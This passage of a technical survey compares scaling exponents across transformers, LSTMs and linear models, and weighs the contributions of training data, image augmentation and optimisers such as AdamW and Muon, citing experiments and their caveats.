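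More recently, Merrill and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to a transformer, a linear model (pure Gated DeltaNet) and a hybrid, using 35 measurements for each. The exponent for size was 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid, and the exponents for data were 0.213 and 0.219, respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the fits show no clear difference between the exponents but don't rule one out.

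Merrill and colleagues made the comparison more precise by setting both exponents to 0.22 for every design. The data constant B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that did not overlap. A transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reduce its data term to the same level. This estimate assumes equal slopes, so it can't be evidence that the slopes are equal. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty, because the transformer formula predicted a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-weight OLMo3, which reached 2.02. That error is about as large as the difference in loss between the 7-billion-weight hybrid (2.14) and transformer (2.17).

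*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a linear model, in 672 runs with 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget. At 22 tokens per weight, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. These exponents describe total loss, without subtracting E, so they are not comparable with the larger ones above. Taken at face value, this small difference would shrink xLSTM's compute multiplier by about 14% for every tenfold increase in compute. Both designs used a recipe developed for xLSTM, which may have favoured it.

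Much of xLSTM's advantage comes from needing less arithmetic than a transformer on long texts. With the same compute, the best xLSTM is larger than the best transformer, and the losses of both designs fall close to a single line when plotted against the number of weights. xLSTM's multiplier therefore depends on text length as well as compute.

*Complex KDA* (2026) fits separate scaling laws to another linear layer, a hybrid and a transformer. The linear layer and the hybrid had a smaller advantage over the transformer when small models were trained on very large numbers of tokens, but the fitted exponents did not clearly reflect this. Using another study's value of E also shifted the exponents.

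Exponents are hard to measure partly because of how researchers choose their runs. If every model trains on 20 tokens per weight, then D = 20N and both terms of the formula become falling powers of N, so many combinations of a and b fit almost equally well. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), Hoffmann's formula, when fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to weights, explained on average 78% of the variation at other ratios. The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another, which had about a sixth of the error of Hoffmann's on the most distant predictions when fitted to a restricted set of runs. With a full grid of runs, the two were about equally accurate on those predictions.

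Theories of scaling mostly predict that details of architecture won't change the scaling exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) predicts that the loss from limited training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training length, and that the losses from limited width and depth fall in inverse proportion to width and depth. With the best model shape and the best balance between model size and training length, the reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), where C is compute. Liu and Gore attribute these exponents to general features, such as the use of softmax, and expect activation functions or normalisation to change only the constants. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from how quickly the relationship between two tokens weakens with distance and how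 much uncertainty falls as the context gets longer. Its predictions matched both GPT-2-style and Llama-style models.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found that exponents changed steadily as the training text became simpler. These theories disagree about whether the data determines the slope. The evidence for them comes mainly from transformers, so it gives little reason to expect the same slope in a very different kind of network.

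### From recurrent networks to transformers

The clearest evidence that architecture can change the slope comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared transformers with LSTMs. The LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017, is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps a short list of numbers as its memory. The transformers had up to 29 million weights and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, and all were trained on passages of 128 tokens.

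They first measured individual changes, including activation functions, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most had a compute multiplier below 2. If the multipliers were independent, all the tested changes, including the move from the LSTM, would have a combined multiplier of 21.7. The measured total was 7.9, so multiplying the results of separate ablations would have greatly overstated the improvement.

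They then measured how loss fell with compute:

| Network | Exponent s |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Replacing the early components with SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary encoding and a newer learning-rate schedule barely changed the slope. But even a slope difference of 0.004 would make the compute multiplier grow by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, which adds up over a large range.

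Recurrence alone probably doesn't explain the LSTM's shallow slope, since xLSTM is also recurrent and scales almost as steeply as a transformer. The slope may be shallow because the LSTM has too little memory. The widest LSTM in these experiments carried 768 numbers from one token to the next, while modern linear layers carry hundreds of thousands.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM:

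| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the individual gains multiply to give the total. The first two gains grow with compute, so a developer with a small budget would have seen much less progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

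Measured progress also depends on the baseline model. For a series of ever larger transformers with mixtures of experts, the multiplier relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, and it would keep growing even if nobody invented anything new. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the multiplier stays at 2, assuming that mixtures of experts give a constant gain.

The total is very uncertain because it depends on small differences in slope. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude and that the slopes might change over that range.

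Tuning could also have affected the results. Gundlach and colleagues chose each architecture's learning rate from runs with only 5% of the usual number of tokens, and the best rate in a short run may not be the best in a full one. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew over the tested range, but only weak evidence for a multiplier of 352.

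### Architecture, recipe and data since 2019

Gains from other designs may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate mixtures of experts by assigning them a constant multiplier of 2. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and predicts a multiplier above 7 at 10²² operations for a model that uses 3.1% of its weights per token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for ordinary transformers if N counts only the weights used per token. These results need not conflict, because a design can keep the same exponents under one measure of size and still gain more from compute when developers also change the number of experts. Some gains appear only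 in long training runs, as with Canon layers, and others shrink as models grow, as with some optimisers.

None of these experiments measures the contribution of better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the improvement usually credited to algorithms comes from data, but offered little detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained every combination of seven published model recipes and seven datasets from 2019 to 2025 at one compute budget, with further runs at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They measured progress by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

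Better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7. The recipes include the architecture, optimiser, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, so the experiment does not isolate architecture. It also begins with GPT-2, after the change from LSTMs to transformers. The result is compatible with Gundlach's, since architecture could have contributed most of the gain before 2019 and relatively little afterwards.

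Patel and Han describe the gains from data and models as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their compute multipliers are less independent than that suggests. The separate gains, 12.0 times for data and 3.7 times for the model, multiply to 44, but the joint improvement they report is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Suppose both separate gains start from the 2019 combination. If the data changes first, data accounts for a gain of 12 times and the model for only 1.25 times. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.7 times and data for about 4 times. Data contributes more in both orders, but the two contributions are almost equal in the second.

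The balance may differ in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. They also suggest that many model improvements are valuable because they stabilize very large training runs, a benefit that a compute multiplier measured in small runs would not capture. But data had a large effect even in NVIDIA's runs with 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, which used thousands of times as much compute. *Physics of Language Models* reports that changing only the dataset raised the average on ten tests from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger gain than Canon layers gave on the same tests.

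## Training data, sampling and augmentation

Patel and Han found that better datasets contributed more to progress since 2019 than better models did. Some researchers go further and argue that the dataset determines everything a network does if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. Comparisons of matched models support part of this claim. At a given loss on general text, a model's benchmark results depend more on its training corpus than on its design. But the design affects how much compute the model needs to reach that loss and, in some experiments, how well it reasons at that loss.

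### What "the data" covers

Two models can draw on the same collection of text and still train on different examples. Developers choose one or more corpora, such as C4 or FineWeb-Edu, and decide how much to sample from each. They filter out documents they consider low-quality, delete duplicates and choose how often to repeat what is left. In image recognition, they also choose how to augment the examples.

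These choices affect one another. Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of code, and trains a model on 500 billion tokens, 30% of them code. The model goes through the code 1.5 times but sees only 39% of the web text. If a filter keeps only the best tenth of the web text, the model goes through that tenth almost four times. A run of 100 billion tokens with the same mix and filter would repeat nothing. A strict filter is therefore easier to justify for a short run than for a long one.

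The best filter can also depend on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) recounts that larger versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, benefited from looser filtering when data was scarce. It describes larger language models also benefiting from looser filtering, even when no text repeats, so repetition cannot be the only reason.

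### The dataset thesis

James Betker argues in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that a model's behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else". Betker had worked at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained many generative models. Betker found that large enough convolutional networks produced the same images as vision transformers, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise. Betker concluded that architecture, hyperparameters and optimiser are only ways of using compute to approximate the dataset. On this view, names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets, not sets of weights.

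The essay describes experience and gives no measurements. Its claim covers only models with enough weights and training time, and real budgets may run out well before two designs converge. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same low loss on the same text. More training also cannot remove every difference, since a model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy arbitrary text that exceeds its memory.

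Two weeks later, Betker took a more moderate position in *Ablations are really important* (2023). Betker still considers data and compute the two most important influences on performance, but adds that two transformers written from scratch by different people will often perform differently. Betker attributes this to unexpected interactions between small decisions, such as the choice of starting weights, normalisation and activation functions.

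A weaker version of the thesis, which is easier to test, predicts that two network designs trained on the same data will do equally well on other tasks once they reach the same loss, however much compute each needs.

### Loss-to-loss scaling

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this prediction by comparing each model's loss on general text with its loss on benchmark questions. The benchmark loss measures how well the model predicts the correct answer, so it can improve even while the model's first choice is still wrong. Both losses fall during training, and every checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, gives one point on a graph of one loss against the other. The points roughly follow a curve:

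L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on general text and L_y the loss on a benchmark. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of these losses that models trained on a particular corpus could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If K = 2, κ = 1, E_x = 2 and E_y = 3, a model with a text loss of 2.9 has a benchmark loss of 2 × (2.9 − 2) + 3 = 4.8. If Llama and Mamba share this curve, both will have a benchmark loss of 4.8 when their text loss reaches 2.9.

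Two models on the same curve may need very different amounts of training to reach the same loss. For example, Llama might reach a loss of 2.9 after 10 billion tokens and Mamba after 13 billion, or 30% more. The formula for the curve includes neither tokens nor compute, so a better architecture can greatly reduce the training a model needs without changing the curve.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, with 200 to 800 for a typical configuration. They trained Llama and Mamba models with up to about 420 million weights and added published models from other developers. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing Llama with Mamba usually moved it slightly, and model size, text length, learning rate, weight decay and learning-rate schedule had almost no effect. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the experiment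 amounts to far fewer than 6,000 separate tests.

They also give losses for individual models after about 8 billion tokens. The table averages these over five collections of general text and five benchmarks. The last column leaves out MMLU.

| Training corpus | Design | Text loss | Benchmark loss | Benchmark loss without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
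| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.76 |

Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same text loss as those trained on C4, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the benchmark loss by at most 0.16. Training on The Pile gives the lowest text loss, but benchmark losses well above those from training on FineWeb-Edu. These results fit the weaker thesis.

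However, MMLU alone accounts for 83% of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4. Llama's MMLU loss is 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4. This difference may reflect familiarity with the format of exam questions more than knowledge, because the loss can change abruptly. For example, a slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52, although it did almost as well as the larger one on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Without MMLU, replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raises Llama's average loss by only 0.16, about as much as the difference between Llama and Mamba when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu. That average combines larger changes in both directions, since C4 made Llama better on two of the four remaining benchmarks and worse on the other two.

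The effect of architecture seems to depend on the training corpus. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama both had a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but on ARC-Easy Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. A smaller pair of models showed a similar gap, so noise is an unlikely explanation. When the models were trained on C4, Llama did better than Mamba on ARC-Easy at both sizes.

Some exceptions could also come from the training recipe or design details. Models trained with plain Adam generally failed to converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out, so their conclusion about optimisers covers only settings in which training converged. Some published models that use the same weights for their first and last layers did not follow the expected curve, perhaps for that reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training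 changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

All the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Allen-Zhu's birth-year test showed that such benchmarks can miss the trouble linear models have finding a fact in a long text, so the shared curve does not show that Mamba retrieves information as well as Llama.

A later experiment also found that a design choice can make a given loss easier to reach without changing the accuracy that goes with it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,500 training runs to compare transformers that normalise before each layer with ones that normalise afterwards. On several benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, accuracy varied with loss in the same way for both designs, but normalising before each layer scaled better over the sizes tested and was easier to tune. The models had at most 134 million weights, too few to test most of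 the abilities that matter in large ones.

### Equal loss and unequal reasoning

The weaker thesis holds less well for tasks that require several steps of reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a large family of models on the same 125 billion tokens. All had 16 layers, but they differed in width, in the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and in how many experts processed each token (2 to 16).

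Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss. It also improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts improved results up to a point, then worsened them, even though the pretraining loss kept falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token through more experts did better at mathematics. Models trained mostly on code showed a similar pattern on two programming tests.

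Nakamura and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reasoning may need more computation per token, which extra experts do not add if the router still selects the same number. Adding experts also leaves less training text per weight. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per weight, or about 6 billion weights for this corpus, while factual recall kept improving in larger models. Changing the learning rate or the starting weights of the output layer also altered the relationship between loss and mathematics scores, so the exception does not arise only from changes in architecture.

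Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, give a second example. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares them with ordinary transformers that had reached the same loss during training. The looped models did better on mathematics problems and on questions about a supplied text, but loss predicted performance on tests of memory very well. The looped models finished training with a higher loss, so comparing loss alone would have underestimated them. In both cases, the models that reasoned better at a given loss did more calculation per token relative to their number of weights.

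These results are compatible with the curves Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, because none of their benchmarks required a worked solution. They also used a measure that produced smoother curves than accuracy would have. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Only 39% of cases closely followed a linear trend, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

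### Comparing corpora directly

The same loss can mean better task performance with some training corpora than with others, so researchers have to compare corpora by testing the models on tasks. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* compares nine corpora this way. The table shows accuracy for some of its models with 1.7 billion weights. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and the last column is the average over the tasks other than CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

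| Corpus | Training tokens | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 67% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| DCLM | 1 trillion | 64% | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 60% | 32% | 23% | 67% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 57% | 26% | 21% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 56% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Comma-0.1 | 300 billion | 50% | 27% | 21% | 56% |
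| CommonCorpus, English part | 300 billion | 47% | 25% | 19% | 53% |

At 1 trillion tokens, training on Nemotron-CC-HQ instead of FineWeb-Edu raises the average score by 7 points, while training on FineWeb-Edu for more than three times as long raises it by only 3. But about three quarters of Nemotron's lead comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 25% and 20%. Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae both contain a lot of text that resembles instructions or worked reasoning, which seems to help especially on these two tests. On the other nine tests, the models trained on the three corpora for 1 trillion tokens score within about 2 points of one another. The gap between FineWeb-Edu and CommonCorpus is spread across more of the tests and is still about 11 points without MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

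The ranking of most corpora was stable across four model sizes, but MixtureVitae rose from eighth of nine for the model with 130 million weights to fourth for the one with 1.7 billion. A developer who tested only the smallest model would probably have rejected it.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models mislead developers in this way. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds, although most of the repeat runs for the smaller sizes stopped early. Some of the corpora differ in only one respect. One set removes code, mathematics or Reddit posts from the Dolma corpus, another mixes Dolma and DCLM in different proportions, and others filter the same web text more or less strictly.

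Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora in pairs, checking whether the one that did better with a small model also did better with 1 billion weights. Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs. Extrapolating from several sizes with a scaling law was no more accurate for the same compute. Part of the difficulty is noise, because for some corpora the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks, even at the largest size.

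A good overall ranking of corpora doesn't guarantee a good choice, because a developer uses only the top one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalyses the DataDecide results and finds that the share of corpus pairs ranked correctly can never guarantee a choice within one point of the best. Scores from models with 530 million weights had a correlation of 0.977 with the final scores, but even this would not strictly rule out the worst possible choice, 12.1 points below the best. These are worst-case limits, and typical mistakes could be much smaller.

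Comparing existing models gives some idea of which training text matters. In the regression across 92 models, Liu and colleagues found that models with more than 20 to 25% code in their training data tended to do better at programming but worse on several language tests. A share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance the two. Models whose output resembled web pages also did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

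Liu and colleagues checked these patterns in training runs, where about 8% code was best for language alone and 15 to 25% was again a reasonable compromise. More web text generally lowered TruthfulQA accuracy, but one measure of loss was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Each model trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the best proportions could differ in a full run.

### Post-training on different base models

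Betker's claim about ChatGPT and Claude concerns assistants, which also differ in their post-training. MixtureVitae blurs the line between pretraining and post-training by including instructions and reasoning examples in pretraining. An experimenter could measure the contribution of post-training data by training several base models on each of several post-training datasets with the same algorithm. The same data may also suit one base model better than another, as Merrill and colleagues suspect happened with OLMo3 and their hybrid.

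Reinforcement learning makes it hard to give two models the same data, because each model produces its own training examples. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has an 8% chance. If rewards depend only on correctness and every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A stronger base model can therefore learn from problems from which a weaker one learns almost nothing.

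Nakamura and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same settings and the GSM8K training problems. Accuracy rose, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Having each model answer every problem 128 times and choosing its most common answer did not remove the pattern either. Differences from pretraining can remain after identical reinforcement learning, even when the pretraining corpus was the same. All models used the same learning rate, so tuning it separately for each might have narrowed the gap.

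### Training images and robustness

Mayilvahanan and colleagues took their method from earlier work on image classifiers, in which researchers plot accuracy on ordinary photographs against accuracy on unusual ones. Most changes to a network or its training leave the relationship between the two unchanged. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Taori and colleagues (2020) and Fang and colleagues (2022) studied what makes models such as CLIP robust to unusual images, and found that only more diverse training data improved this robustness significantly. More diverse data might teach a network more general features, but it might also contain more images like the unusual ones in the test.

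### Texture bias and augmentation

Augmentation can change a network's behaviour even when the underlying photographs stay the same. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith studied this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), using 1,200 artificial images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant's skin. People usually classify these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classify them by texture. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. A standard ResNet-50's answers matched the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

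Hermann and colleagues then changed the training of ResNet-50 one step at a time:

| Change, in the order added | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorting colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blurring | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Adding noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Applying the alterations more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
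| Training for 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape bias rose by 42.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. However, the first two changes added 11.2 points of shape bias without lowering accuracy. Accuracy on sketches, which contain little texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the whole series.

These effects partly overlap, although Hermann and colleagues call them additive. In separate tests, distorting colours added 6.3 points of shape bias, blurring added 5.7 and noise added 11.2, which sum to 23.2. When combined, they added only 16.6.

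Cropping matters because the standard method can cut out as little as 8% of an image. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline, so the network learns that texture is more reliable. Centre crops show the whole object more often. The table shows their effect on the shape bias of ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network:

| | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
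| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |

Switching from random to centre crops adds 9.3 points for AlexNet and 8.9 for ResNet-50. The gap between the two networks is 8.7 points with random crops and 9.1 with centre crops, so changing the crops has about the same effect as changing the architecture. ResNet-50 with centre crops scores almost the same as AlexNet with random crops. The two effects are nearly additive, with an interaction of only 9.3 − 8.9 = 0.4 points. Centre crops also lower each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by nearly 6 points.

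The effect of cropping varies by architecture. Centre crops added only 4.6 points in VGG16 and 4.8 in Inception-ResNet v2, two other convolutional networks. With random crops, the four networks ranged from 11.2% to 28.2%, a 17-point gap that is larger than the effect of changing the crops in any of them. Architecture can matter more than one augmentation setting, although the full series of changes to ResNet-50's training had a much larger effect than either.

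Convolution does not appear to cause the texture bias. ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a convolutional version trained with the same settings. AlexNet and ResNet-50 could also learn to recognise shapes when the labels required it. On pictures of large letters made of smaller ones, both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

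Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data a network sees matters most. Whether this supports Betker depends on what counts as the dataset. If the dataset is only the collection of photographs, these networks are a counterexample, because they trained on the same photographs and behaved very differently. If it also includes the crops and distortions, the results fit Betker's view better, but the dataset then includes much of what image researchers call the training recipe.

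An effect of augmentation can also be mistaken for an effect of the loss function. SimCLR trains a network without labels, using a loss that rewards similar representations for two altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR also uses stronger augmentation, and when Hermann and colleagues added that augmentation to training with labels, the shape bias rose to 40.4%.

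## Optimisers and loss functions

Researchers can easily credit a loss function with an effect of augmentation, as the SimCLR result shows. But loss functions and optimisers also have effects of their own. An optimiser influences how fast the loss falls and which solution training reaches among the many that fit the same examples. In careful tests, newer optimisers save less compute than early reports suggested, and a lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after further training.

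### How SGD, AdamW and Muon update a matrix

Gradient descent on random batches is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. For a weight matrix W with gradient G and learning rate η, its rule is:

W ← W − ηG

Most optimisers replace G with M, a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out differences between batches. AdamW also keeps S, a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

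W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηM / (√S + ε)

The square root and the division apply to each weight separately. λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √S lets a weight with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients.

Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Every matrix M equals a product PΣQᵀ, where P and Q contain perpendicular directions of length one and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which M stretches those directions. Muon sets every non-zero singular value to one:

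W ← W − ηPQᵀ

Suppose the first gradient has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It turns (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 9 and 1. With a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay, the three optimisers would subtract these matrices:

| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 9 and 1 |
| AdamW | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
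| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

On its first step, AdamW divides each gradient entry by its absolute value, which here removes the weaker direction. If the gradient instead had the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), which give the same singular values, AdamW's update would be identical to Muon's. How AdamW treats weak directions therefore depends on how they line up with individual weights, while Muon always takes equal steps in weak and strong directions.

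Finding P and Q exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates PQᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. Developers usually train the embedding table and the output layer with AdamW instead.

### Speed under careful tuning

Inventors of new optimisers have often reported matching AdamW's loss with half the training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, using one to eight times the standard 20 training tokens per weight.

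Weak baselines explain many of the earlier reports. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made a 100-million-weight model train up to twice as fast. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of its averaged gradients.

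Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately. They tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. After six such searches for each optimiser, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or data. For the largest models, they extrapolated the settings with a fitted formula.

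Each optimiser's speedup is the estimated number of tokens AdamW would need to match its loss, divided by the number it used. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest all used matrix operations. They included Muon and SOAP, which rotates the gradient to line up with its main directions before applying Adam. Their advantage grew with the amount of data but shrank with model size, from as much as 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Muon was best with less data, and SOAP overtook it in the longest runs.

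With 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion training tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 67.0%. A 1.1-fold saving in tokens may not save much time either, since matrix operations can make each step take nearly 10% longer.

The decline at the largest size is less certain than the other results. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings against a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from their best. The same caution applies to their forecast, from a formula fitted to 16 runs, that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

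They also warn against ranking optimisers before training ends, because the loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls. While the learning rate is high, the weights jump around a region of low loss without settling, which temporarily raises the loss. As a simplified example, suppose this jumping raises optimiser A's loss from 3.00 to 3.10 and optimiser B's from 3.04 to 3.07. B leads until the learning rate falls, and then A finishes ahead.

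### A benchmark with a different winner

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models and reached a different ranking. In their largest models, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly beat every other optimiser. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS tries to remove some of the noise that comes from using a limited batch. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS, but they did not test AdEMAMix.

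Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradient estimates, so optimisers that reduce noise should have an advantage at those sizes. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

This explanation does not fit the results for MARS well. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones. Their 720-million-weight models used batches of a million tokens, well within the range that should favour Muon, yet MARS still outperformed Muon. Differences in tuning seem to explain the results for those models better. Semenov and colleagues mostly used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004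 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate for the embeddings separately.

The name "Muon" also refers to more than one recipe. The original version applied no weight decay to the main weight matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that adding it greatly improved results at all three sizes they compared.

The two groups agree that weight decay matters and that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training. Lowering it to 1% of its peak worked much better than stopping at the usual 10%. Semenov and colleagues also showed that using the settings from a single codebase can determine which optimiser performs better. SOAP beat AdamW with settings common in one popular codebase, but lost to it with a lower final learning rate, more weight decay and no extra term in the loss.

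### Training time and larger models

Both benchmarks cover only language models and mainly count tokens. The AlgoPerf competition instead measured the time needed to reach a target score on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. In the main contest, each entry had five tuning trials per task, and the organisers repeated the procedure five times and took the median.

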